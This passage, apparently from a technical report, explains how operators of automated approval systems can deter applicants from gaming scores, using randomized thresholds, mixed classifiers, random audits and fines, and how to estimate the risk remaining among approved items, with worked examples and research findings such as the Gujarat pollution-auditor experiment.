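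In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a game between a fixed classifier and a fixed attack has no equilibrium, so at least one side can always do better by changing its choice.

### The most efficient rule and the temptation to drop it

Braverman and Garg put the worked example into a general form. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend to pass. If p(x) is the chance of approval at score x, they proved that one of the most efficient rules always satisfies

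p(x′) − p(x) ≤ cost(x, x′) for every pair of scores

Under such a rule, nobody gains by changing their score. In the paper's example, with scores from 1 to 100, the operator could approve people at 49 a third of the time, people at 50 two-thirds of the time and everyone from 51 up. With one person at each score, this rule makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, and nobody spends anything. The fixed threshold of 52 makes no mistakes, but the people at 50 and 51 spend a total of 1 to reach it.

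The random rule is better only if the operator cares about applicants' spending as much as about its own mistakes. At half that weight, the fixed threshold would be better, with a loss of 0.5 compared with 0.67 for the random rule. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem no longer holds once spending counts for less than accuracy. A company that ignores the burden on applicants may therefore see little reason to randomize when it can raise its threshold instead.

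Randomness can also improve accuracy when the operator cannot raise the threshold. In another of their examples, half the applicants are unqualified but can imitate the qualified half by giving up half of what approval is worth to them. Any fixed rule treats both groups alike and is right half the time. If the operator instead approves everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't, imitation is no longer worthwhile and accuracy rises to 75%.

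But once nobody is gaming the scores, they are accurate again, and the operator could be right every time by applying a fixed threshold. Braverman and Garg proved that the operator always has this incentive to switch when a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. If the operator switches, people will learn to game the fixed threshold.

They propose making the information noisier, for example by restricting what the operator may see, and then using a fixed threshold. The noise makes approval uncertain, and the operator can't remove the noise later. In the example with two groups, this also gives 75% accuracy. In a model with two equally qualified groups that face different costs of gaming, enough noise makes the rule equally accurate for both. All these results concern a single score, while many real systems use dozens of features.

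### Mixing two classifiers

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features. Their operator publishes two classifiers and flips a coin to decide which one to use each time. They allow other mixtures too, including one that always uses the same classifier, so the best mixture can never be worse than the best single classifier. For an even mixture of two, they show that

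error of the mixture = R* + ½ · (e₁ + e₂ − Λ)

All errors here are measured after people have responded to the rule. R* is the error of the best single classifier, e₁ and e₂ are how far above R* the two classifiers' errors are when each is used alone, and Λ is how much mixing reduces the sum of their errors. The mixture therefore beats every single classifier exactly when Λ > e₁ + e₂.

Choosing at random between two classifiers can discourage gaming in three ways, which Geary and Gouk call dilution, deterrence and settling. Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to a loan applicant whose honest application both classifiers would reject. One classifier depends on stated income and the other on account history, and the cost of faking both is the sum of the separate costs.

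| Cost of faking income | Cost of faking history | Response to either classifier alone | Response to the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | $300 | Fakes what it checks | Fakes both and always passes |
| $200 | $700 | Fakes what it checks | Fakes income and passes half the time (dilution) |
| $700 | $700 | Fakes what it checks | Fakes nothing (deterrence) |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | Fakes nothing | Fakes nothing |

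An applicant can settle when one of the classifiers already approves them. Faking the account history would cost $700 but raise the chance of approval by only 50 percentage points, which is worth $500, so the applicant accepts the existing odds.

The first and last rows of the table show why mixing helps only when gaming is moderately difficult. Mixing can also hurt good applicants who would otherwise game their way past a classifier that misjudged them. For each applicant affected, mixing reduces errors if the applicant is bad and increases them by the same amount if the applicant is good. Mixing therefore works best with two accurate classifiers that rely on different information, so that most applicants who can game one but not both are bad.

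Geary and Gouk tested this with decision trees on three public datasets. Mixtures of two trees were more accurate than the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices. These are the largest gains across the costs of gaming tested, so an operator facing a different cost should expect less. At one cost level on the credit data, the mixture did worse than the single tree. Using more than two trees brought little further improvement.

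Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied how often to use each of two classifiers. They found that the operator should usually either choose evenly between them or use only the better one. Even mixing is best against highly targeted attacks, while using one classifier is typically best against indiscriminate ones. In their simplest model, the operator gives weight β to confusing an attacker who tries to copy the rule, and weight 1 − β to ordinary accuracy. Even mixing is best if

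β · Δ > (1 − β) · (ε₁ − ε₂)

where Δ is how often the two classifiers disagree, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates of the worse and the better one. If they disagree on 10% of items and one makes 2 percentage points more errors, the operator should mix evenly whenever β is above one-sixth. In tests on spam, the benefit faded as the classifiers received more training data, probably because they became more alike.

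A published mixture also keeps its accuracy better than a secret classifier when people share what they learn. Geary and Gouk simulated applicants who reported their results to one another, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, a single secret tree was about as accurate as the mixture or more accurate. On the card fraud data, its accuracy fell below the mixture's within 100 reports. The mixture kept its advantage because applicants who know both trees still don't know which one the next coin flip will select.

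### When applicants can try again

That protection depends on limiting attempts. When the threshold is drawn from 0.6 to 1.0, an application that scores 0.7 passes 25% of the time. If every resubmission gets a new draw, the chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 25% chance of approval, five independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one approval. The loan officers at the European bank, who averaged nearly two attempts per application, would have improved their chances this way without changing any figures.

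Retries also bring back the incentive to game. With one attempt, the fraudster at 0.6 had no reason to raise the score. With two, the fraudster can raise it to 0.76 at a cost of 0.48 and have a 64% chance of passing at least once. To remove the incentive, the operator would have to double the range of possible thresholds. With three attempts, the range would have to cover the entire scale.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They studied randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A version that reused the same noise withstood repeated attempts better than the usual version, which draws new noise for each attempt.

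They conclude that randomness contributes little to such defenses, but one of their results only partly supports this. DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, classified 88% of attacked images correctly in its random form and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%. Some randomness may therefore make an attack harder to design, even though it also lets an attacker benefit from repeating a finished attack.

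Attackers can also study a random rule by repeating inputs. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who submits each test item several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This increased the attack's success rate by 16.7%. *ADS-C* (2026) presents a defense against copying a classifier. The defense avoids this problem by applying the same random change each time it receives the same input, but it also repeats any mistake it makes on that input.

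An approval gate could likewise draw one threshold per applicant and keep it. The draw would have to depend on the person rather than the exact input, or applicants could get a new threshold by changing a pixel or rounding a figure. But an applicant could then search for the threshold, and five well-chosen attempts would narrow a range of 0.4 to about 0.01. For the fraudster at 0.6, a known threshold is worth gaming if it is below 0.93, as 83% of draws are. A fixed draw at least prevents applicants from pooling what they learn, since their thresholds are drawn independently. Either way, the operator has to limit attempts and link new accounts to old ones.

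Noise in the scores has the same weakness as noise in the threshold. In *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026) studied US university applicants who retake a standardized test. Some universities use the best complete sitting, while others combine the best section scores across sittings. Both policies reward lucky results, and the second does so more. Suppose a test has two equally weighted sections, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. If preparation stays the same, a second attempt raises the final score by an average of 0.40σ under the first policy and 0.56σ under the second. Wealthier applicants gain more because they can afford more attempts.

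*Best vs. All* (2021) finds that this advantage disappears if applicants must report every attempt, because equally able students then have the same chance of admission whatever their resources. An approval gate could also use every attempt rather than only the best one. That would reduce the benefit of retrying, but an applicant who corrected a genuine mistake would need a way to have the first attempt disregarded.

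### Equal cases and unequal results

Under a random threshold, two identical applications can get different results. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may forbid this in some settings. Geary and Gouk acknowledge the objection but argue that a cautious fixed classifier is not perfectly fair either, because its users know it will reject some good applicants, often those least able to game it.

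Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) go further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, arguing that fairness sometimes requires chance. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a claim to something even if someone else's claim is slightly stronger. If two patients have nearly equal claims to a kidney, always choosing the stronger claim gives the other patient no chance of receiving it. A weighted lottery gives both a chance while favoring the stronger claim. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so a small difference in scores may not reflect a real difference between two people.

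They also worry about many organizations rejecting the same people. If five lenders use the same model and a fixed threshold of 0.8, an honest applicant who scores 0.7 fails at all five. If each lender instead draws its own threshold uniformly between 0.6 and 1.0, the applicant has a 76% chance of passing at least once. But a fraudster with the same score is just as likely to pass, because each application is another draw, like a retry.

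The kidney argument applies only partly to automatic approval. A lender or payment company usually has no fixed number of approvals to give out, so approving one applicant need not deprive another. Reviewers' time is scarce, however, and choosing at random who waits for a review is easier to defend than choosing at random who gets a loan.

Lotteries for research grants offer a partial model. The 2026 paper *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* describes how funders commonly accept the best proposals, reject the worst and give those in the middle equal chances. It proposes raising the chance of selection gradually with the score instead, so that a small change in a review cannot cause a large jump. Such jumps also make gaming more rewarding. If everyone from 0.6 to 1.0 had a 50% chance of approval, an applicant at 0.59 could gain that chance by spending only 0.03.

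### Random review instead of refusal

Braverman and Garg, and also Geary and Gouk, treat a failed draw as a refusal. An approval gate can instead send the item to a reviewer, which greatly reduces the harm to honest people. The honest application at 0.85 would still pass immediately 62.5% of the time, and otherwise a competent reviewer would approve it after a delay. The applicant would also have less reason to inflate the score, since that would only save time.

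A fraudster still has a lot to gain by avoiding review, unless reviewers miss most fraud. If reviewers catch 80% of bad applications, a fraudster whose application is sent to review still has a 20% chance of approval, so avoiding review is worth 0.8 instead of 1. The range of possible thresholds then needs to be only 0.27 wide instead of 0.33.

The number of extra reviews depends on how many items score near the threshold. In the earlier example, the gate sends 10,000 items a day to reviewers, who can handle 11,000. Suppose the operator replaces its fixed threshold with a random one centered on the same score. Within the random threshold's range, 2,000 items a day score below the old threshold and 6,000 score above it, spread evenly on each side.

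| Items within the range | Reviewed under the fixed threshold | Reviewed under the random threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 below the old threshold | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 6,000 above the old threshold | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The extra 1,000 reviews use up all the spare capacity, so a small surge of doubtful items would create a backlog. The gate also approves 500 items a day that reviewers would previously have checked. If 3% of those are bad, 15 more bad items pass each day. To reduce the total, the random threshold has to prevent more than 15 bad items a day from getting through by gaming.

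Most of the high-scoring items that reviewers receive will be good, so a manager may be tempted to see checking them as a waste of time, as Braverman and Garg describe. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness, so that outsiders can confirm that the operator makes the draws it has announced.

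## Auditing a random sample of approved items

A random threshold sends some high-scoring items to reviewers before approval, while a random audit checks items after approval. The operator approves items immediately, then selects some at random, with a known probability, for a full check. Honest people don't have to wait for approval, and someone who lied to get it may still be caught. Audits also supply true labels for approved items, which the operator needs to estimate residual risk.

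### When a lie stops paying

Suppose that approval is worth 1, and that an applicant whose lie comes to light loses the approval and pays a fine c. If the operator audits a share p of approvals and every audit finds the lie, then

expected gain from lying = 1 − (1 + c) · p

Lying no longer benefits a submitter on average once the audit rate p reaches 1/(1 + c), where c is the fine divided by the value of approval. Auditing 10% of approvals is enough if the fine is 9 times the value of approval, and 1% is enough if it is 99 times. Without a fine, the operator would have to audit every approval.

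This calculation comes from *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020), which studies agencies that allocate help, such as housing for homeless people, partly based on what applicants report about themselves.

A fixed fine deters small frauds better than large ones. If the fine is $1,000, auditing 17% of approvals deters a $200 fraud, but deterring a $5,000 fraud requires auditing 83%.

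The formula also assumes that every audit finds the lie and that the operator always collects the fine. If an audit finds the lie with probability q, and the operator manages to collect the fine with probability r, the required rate becomes

p ≥ 1 / (q · (1 + r · c))

With c = 9, the rates are:

| Audit finds the lie | Operator collects the fine | Audit rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Always | 10% |
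| Half the time | Always | 20% |
| Always | One time in five | 36% |
| Half the time | One time in five | 71% |
| Always | Never | 100% |
| Half the time | Never | No rate is high enough |

Some lies are easy to miss, such as leaving debts out of a loan application. Loan officers at the European bank did this despite the bank's random checks.

Disposable identities make bans a weak penalty. A fraudster who can replace a banned account for $50 effectively faces a $50 fine. For a $500 fraud, c is then 0.1, and the operator would have to audit 91% of approvals. Even that assumes the operator can recover the $500. Estornell and colleagues' agency audits applicants before giving them anything, but if a gate approves payments in a second, the money may be gone before the audit. Auditing every approval would then still leave the fraudster with a $450 profit.

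Audits therefore work best when the operator still holds something the applicant wants. A marketplace that pays its sellers a week after each sale can withhold the money, and a lender can stop the later installments of a loan. When an account has nothing to lose, audits can still limit the damage by getting it banned. At an audit rate of 10%, a fraudster gets an average of nine frauds through before an audit catches one.

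### Where to audit when lies cost nothing

Strategic agents often stop just above the threshold, but Estornell and colleagues proved that auditing only the items there is a mistake when lying takes no effort. An applicant who can claim an income of $90,000 as easily as $60,000 will choose whichever claim is less likely to be audited.

Suppose that the operator can audit 9,000 of its 90,000 daily approvals, and that the fine is again 9.

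| | 10% everywhere | 20% near the threshold, 5% above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of the 30,000 approvals near the threshold | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Audits of the 60,000 approvals well above it | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected gain from a lie that lands near the threshold | 0 | −1 |
| Expected gain from a lie that lands well above it | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the uneven policy, liars simply exaggerate more. The same number of audits, spread evenly, removes the incentive altogether.

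The operator can still skip some approvals. Estornell and colleagues call an approved application suspicious if the applicant might have fallen below the threshold by telling the truth. Some applicants would qualify on the agency's own records whatever they wrote on the form, so auditing them is a waste. An application with an impossible combination of answers must be false, and the agency should always check it. The best policy audits all suspicious approvals at the same rate:

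audit rate = number of audits available / number of suspicious approvals

or 100% if there are enough audits for all of them. "Best" here means that the policy leaves the smallest possible gain for the applicant with the most to gain from lying, assuming that everyone else tells the truth.

If 30,000 of the 90,000 approvals would have passed regardless of what applicants wrote, auditing 10% of the other 60,000 requires 6,000 audits instead of 9,000. But the reviewers in the earlier example had time for only 1,000 extra cases a day. They could audit 1.7% of the 60,000, which deters lying only if the fine is at least 59 times the value of approval.

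Identifying the applicants who would have passed anyway is computationally intractable in general. It is easy when the score adds up points for separate answers and any combination of answers is possible. The operator can then replace every self-reported answer with the worst plausible one and check whether the application still passes.

An operator that audits a fixed number of approved items each day checks a smaller share of them on busy days, and an attacker could create a busy day by submitting thousands of harmless items that pass. Auditing a fixed percentage avoids this, but the number of audits then varies.

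### Where to audit when bigger lies cost more

Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that lying may itself have costs, which their model leaves out. Such costs affect how far from the threshold liars end up. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that people fake just enough to reach the threshold when each additional unit of faking has a cost and the chance of detection depends only on which feature is false. In that case, it makes sense to audit more heavily near the threshold, because the false reports are concentrated there.

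The operator must still audit higher scores enough to stop liars from moving there. Say that each extra point of score costs a share k of the value of approval. Someone who starts just below the threshold and lies to reach a score d points above it can expect to gain

1 − k · d − (1 + c) · p(d)

where p(d) is the audit rate at that score. The rate that reduces this gain to zero falls steadily as d rises. Adding a minimum rate p_min gives the rule

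p(d) = the larger of p_min and (1 − k · d) / (1 + c)

For example, the threshold might be 70 on a scale of 100, with each point costing 5% of the value of approval, a fine of 9 and a minimum audit rate of 2%. If approvals are spread evenly within each range of scores below, the rule requires:

| Score | Approvals a day | Audit rate | Audits a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 to 80 | 15,000 | 10%, falling to 5% | 1,125 |
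| 80 to 86 | 15,000 | 5%, falling to 2% | 525 |
| 86 to 100 | 60,000 | 2% | 1,200 |
| Total | 90,000 | | 2,850 |

This deters the same lies as a uniform rate of 10% with less than a third of the audits, as long as the operator has not overestimated the cost of a point.

The minimum rate guards against an error in the cost estimate. An attacker who edits pixels may be able to add points with almost no effort, and attackers who imitate a model often overshoot the threshold to be safe. At a rate of 2%, a lie that takes no effort and scores above 86 still has an expected gain of 0.8, so the minimum rate doesn't deter these attackers, but it gives the operator a chance of finding them. If audits of high-scoring items keep finding lies, the cost estimate was wrong, and the operator should raise the rate for those items toward 10%.

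### A price on each feature

Because Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model gives each feature its own audit rate, a lender might check stated income on some applications and stated assets on others. Each audit rate adds to the price of faking that feature:

full price of faking = cost of the fake + p · Δ

where p is the audit rate for that feature. The stakes Δ are the difference between how well off the applicant is after approval and after getting caught. The applicant compares this price with the cost of qualifying honestly and with the value of approval. Faking stops paying when its full price reaches the lower of those two.

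In one example, approval is worth 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 1, so the stakes are 2. An applicant who falls short can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake a higher income for 0.3, or fake larger assets for 0.2.

| Audit rates | Full price of faking income | Full price of faking assets | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | Fake assets |
| 5% on both | 0.4 | 0.3 | Fake assets |
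| 15% on income, 20% on assets | 0.6 | 0.6 | Earn the credential |
| 40% on both | 1.1 | 1.0 | Earn the credential |

Rates of 15% and 20% are just enough because they make each fake cost as much as the credential. The applicant is then indifferent between them, so a cautious lender would audit slightly more. The simpler formula, with a fine of 1, would have required a rate of 50%. Lower rates suffice because faking already costs something and the applicant has an honest way to qualify. Without that honest option, the lender would have to audit 35% of income claims and 40% of asset claims, and the applicant would give up instead of improving.

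Auditing only one feature leads applicants to lie about another, just as auditing only one range of scores moves the lies to another range. If the lender audited 20% of asset claims but only 5% of income claims, the applicant would fake income at a full price of 0.4. To prevent this, the lender has to make every available fake too expensive. With a fixed number of audits and many features, choosing which features to cover can become computationally intractable, because different applicants can fake different combinations. The choice is much easier if the lender can buy as many checks as it wants at a set price.

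Audits can also let a lender keep using a helpful feature. Stated assets, for example, help to identify honest borrowers who will repay, but they are so easy to invent that a lender may have to ignore them without audits.

In the model, a small lie is as likely to be detected as a large one on the same feature. If larger lies are easier to detect, an applicant may do better by spreading small lies over several features, and treating each feature separately no longer describes the applicant's choice accurately.

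Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that some gaming can remain under the best policy. People differ in how much they lose if an audit catches them, and it may cost too much to deter those with the least to lose. They treat every deterred person as worth the same to the operator. At an approval gate, though, the people with the least to lose may be professional fraudsters with disposable accounts, who can do the most damage.

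### Honest people who fail an audit

Audits can also wrongly flag honest applicants, who may have lost a payslip or whose employer may not answer the phone. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this happens to some honest people, who then suffer the same penalty as liars. More auditing helps until the rate is high enough to deter lying. Raising it further only accuses more honest people, and if it keeps rising, some of them will stop applying.

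Frequent audits with mild penalties can deter applicants as much as rare audits with severe ones, because applicants respond only to p · Δ. But the two approaches affect honest people differently. Suppose the operator approves 90,000 items a day, nearly all from honest people, and audits wrongly flag 1% of the honest people they check.

| | Frequent and mild | Rare and severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
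| Audit rate | 10% | 1% |
| Stakes | 10 | 100 |
| Audits a day | 9,000 | 900 |
| Honest people wrongly flagged a day | about 90 | about 9 |
| Their total loss | 900 | 900 |

The total loss is the same, but under the severe policy nine people bear all of it. If the harm to a person grows with the square of the loss, as in one version of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the severe policy does ten times as much harm.

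It is also much cheaper for the operator. A company that isn't harmed by its false accusations will prefer the harshest penalty the law allows and as few audits as possible. Society would be better off with more audits and milder penalties. A right of appeal would reduce the harm from mistakes, but the model doesn't include one.

### Spreading scarce inspections

Operators often have far more items than they can inspect. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday, triggering more than 30,000 alerts for possible misuse. Most of the alerts are false alarms.

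Researchers study this problem as an audit game. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), an organization chooses how likely it is to inspect each possible target, and an attacker who knows these probabilities picks the most profitable target.

Suppose an organization has time for one inspection, and an attacker can choose one of three frauds, worth $1,000, $400 or $150. If the inspection catches the attacker, the fraud fails and the attacker pays a $200 fine.

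| Fraud | Chance of inspection | Attacker's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 2/3 | $200 |
| $400 | 1/3 | $200 |
| $150 | 0 | $150 |

The best plan makes the two larger frauds equally attractive to the attacker. If the organization always inspected the $1,000 item, the attacker would take the $400 one without risk. The organization has no reason to inspect the $150 item, because the attacker can expect to gain more from either of the larger ones. The same logic supports Estornell and colleagues' uniform rate when all approvals are worth the same amount. When items differ in value, the more valuable ones need higher inspection rates.

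Blocki and colleagues also let the organization choose the fine, but a higher fine harms the organization even when nobody breaks the rules. In a hospital, for example, the threat of heavy fines can make staff fearful and less productive. The best fine may therefore be lower than the maximum, which is another reason not to replace audits with harsh penalties.

Yan, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to queues of alerts. An auditor who always starts with the most serious type of alert may never reach the others, so an employee can safely commit violations of those types. In their method, the auditor picks the order of types at random and limits the time spent on each. In a small simulation with five potential attackers and about 19 routine alerts, the attackers' expected gains totaled 12.3 when the auditor could check two alerts and fell just below zero when the auditor could check eight.

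The researchers also tested the method on Vanderbilt's records and on the same German credit data that Cartella and colleagues attacked. The method did better than simpler rules, but they had to invent the attackers' gains and penalties.

Warnings can help a limited number of audits deter more misuse. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that sometimes tells a user that it may investigate a suspicious request, which the user can then withdraw. Suppose that the auditor can check only 5% of suspicious requests, but deterring misuse takes a 10% chance of an audit. A uniform rate of 5% deters nobody. If the system instead warns a random half of the users and the auditor checks 10% of the requests that go ahead after a warning, the warned attackers will withdraw. The same number of audits then stops half the attacks.

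In tests on more than 10 million real visits to Vanderbilt's records, this approach gave the auditor better expected results than methods without warnings, though the results again depended on assumed payoffs. Warnings can also scare off people with a legitimate reason to open a record, which in a hospital could delay treatment.

According to the same paper, Los Angeles police have used similar game theory to randomize road checkpoints at the city's international airport, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used it to randomize which international flights carry marshals. This shows that randomized inspection is practical, but not how many attacks it deters.

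### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). Factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing the work properly cost up to about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

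The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about the 20% rate.
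- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, the readings in auditors' reports bunched just below the legal limits, like the Colombian poverty scores. The table shows the share of smoke-particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

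| Source of readings | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles, but 59% of repeat measurements exceeded it. The repeat measurements did not bunch below the limit, so the pattern came from false reports, not from factories carefully controlling their emissions. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The new system reduced this share by about 80%.

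Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports had an effect where the regulator was likely to penalize the factory. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases at over ten times the limit.

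The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the random checks. Checks alone might have achieved little if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and auditors might have accepted higher pay without reporting more honestly if that had been the only change. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better firms.

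Two other results suggest that the bonuses for accuracy and the checks each helped. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old system after someone had recently rechecked their work. Neither comparison was randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on the checks tentative.

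They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. That fits their view that pay and monitoring work best together.

The 20% rate applied to all readings, regardless of how they compared with the limit. Checking only readings just below the limit would have caught many lies at first, but an auditor who invents numbers can just as easily write down a lower one. Estornell and colleagues' argument for a uniform rate therefore applies well here, except that very low readings might have attracted attention for other reasons.

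Gujarat's auditors were certified firms that hoped to get more work from the same system and could lose their certification. That makes them more like a bank's loan officers, or the agencies that sell Meta's ads, than like an anonymous fraudster who can open a new account the next day. The experiment is good evidence that random checks can work as part of a wider reform when the people who supply the information have something to lose. If it had run for longer than two years, the engineers who repeated the measurements might also have started to collude with the auditors.

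## Measuring the risk left among approved items

In Gujarat, the regulator learned how much the factories really polluted only when engineers repeated the measurements. The operator of an approval gate likewise doesn't know how many bad items passed, because nobody has checked them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Verified outcomes exist only for the items that somebody chose to examine, and that choice usually depends on the score.

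In the running example, the gate sends 10,000 items a day to reviewers, and 910 of them (9.1%) are bad. Only 0.1% of approved items are bad, so the reviewers' figure would overstate residual risk by a factor of about ninety. It also wouldn't change if an attacker got 200 shaped items past the gate, since none of them would reach a reviewer. Counting complaints understates the risk. If only 30 of the 90 bad approvals have led to a complaint so far, the apparent rate is 0.03%.

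*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how this bias arises in the anti-fraud departments of online sellers. Investigations take minutes to days, and fraud notices from outside can take weeks to arrive. Investigators overlook well-hidden fraud. When the system blocks a payment automatically, the company never finds out whether it was fraudulent.

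The same bias can affect the model itself. Revelas, Boldea and Werker's *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) studied insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and then update the model on the results. In simulations, the model could get stuck on the wrong answer. It learned correctly when the insurer picked claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, so that even the safest-looking claims could be investigated. The general conditions for this are still a conjecture.

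### How many audits support a limit

The simplest estimate of residual risk comes from a random sample of the approved pool. If reviewers fully check n items and find k bad ones, the estimate is k/n. For an upper limit, the operator can use the same exact binomial method that sets the threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, write it as

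upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k)

where BetaInv is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. If the sample contains no bad items, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). The number of clean audits that supports a limit α is then

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up

At 95% confidence, the required sample sizes are:

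| Bad items found | Audits for a 2% limit | Audits for a 0.1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 149 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 236 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 313 | 6,294 |

(The earlier figure of about 6,900 clean approvals for a 0.1% limit used 99.9% confidence.)

The operator has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who plans 149 audits, finds a bad item and then continues to 236 gives the pool two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%. A pool that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the true rate of bad items is 1%, a sample of 149 contains none only 22% of the time.

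Dong and Shinnou also give a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. It is a poor choice for rare errors because, with no bad items found, it needs 3,745 audits to support a 2% limit, 25 times as many as the exact bound.

An operator who tests several thresholds on the same audits must again divide δ by the number of thresholds. For 20 thresholds and a 2% limit, the minimum rises from 149 clean audits to 297. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction, but their step-by-step method omits it, so anyone who follows those steps as written loses the guarantee.

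### Weighting and stratified samples

The audits that deter lying most cheaply may cover some scores more heavily than others, and the raw share of bad items in such a sample is misleading. The remedy is to count each bad item as 1/p items, where p was its chance of selection:

estimated number of bad approvals = sum of 1/p over the bad items found

Suppose the operator audits 20% of the 30,000 approvals near the threshold and 5% of the 60,000 farther above it. The 6,000 audits near the threshold find 12 bad items, and the other 3,000 find 3. The raw rate is 15 in 9,000, or 0.17%. Dividing each count by its audit rate gives a weighted estimate of 60 bad items in each group, or 120 in 90,000 overall, which is 0.13%.

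The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to a weighted total, but the operator can calculate a 97.5% bound for each group and add them, which gives a limit of about 0.31% at 95% confidence. Most of that comes from the higher scores, where each bad item found represents 20. The operator must also record the selection probabilities when sampling. An audit ordered after a complaint has no known selection probability, and the estimate doesn't cover items that could never have been selected.

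Stratified sampling uses the scores to reduce the number of audits. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, divided comments into bins by a classifier's score and had people label a random sample from each bin. The overall estimate is

estimated rate = Σ (share of all items in the bin × bad rate in the bin's sample)

One method is to label a small pilot sample from every bin, then label more items from the bins where the results were most mixed. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias its results, because people supply all the labels. In a simulation on 1.7 million news comments, the best design needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, but the worst designs saved no labels.

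Without such savings, estimating a rare rate precisely takes far more labels than supporting an upper limit. Wei and colleagues calculate how many random labels will put an estimate within a fifth of the true rate, with 95% probability:

| True rate | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

The last figure is more than the example gate approves in a day. An operator with a very low error rate may therefore be able to show only that the rate is below some limit.

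Stratifying by score can miss attacks that overshoot the threshold. Items with the highest scores are usually clean, so an efficient design samples few of them, but an attack that maximizes confidence puts its items in that group. An operator should keep a minimum audit rate in the top bin even if past samples contained no bad items.

### Estimating a rate and catching a campaign

A sample large enough to estimate the overall rate may still miss a small attack completely. If an attacker gets m shaped items approved and the operator audits a share p of approvals, the chance of auditing at least one of them is

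1 − (1 − p)^m

An operator who audits 1% of approvals has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 200 shaped items in the earlier attack. If there were only 20 such items, the chance would fall to 18%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the operator would have to audit 14% of approvals, or about 12,500 a day.

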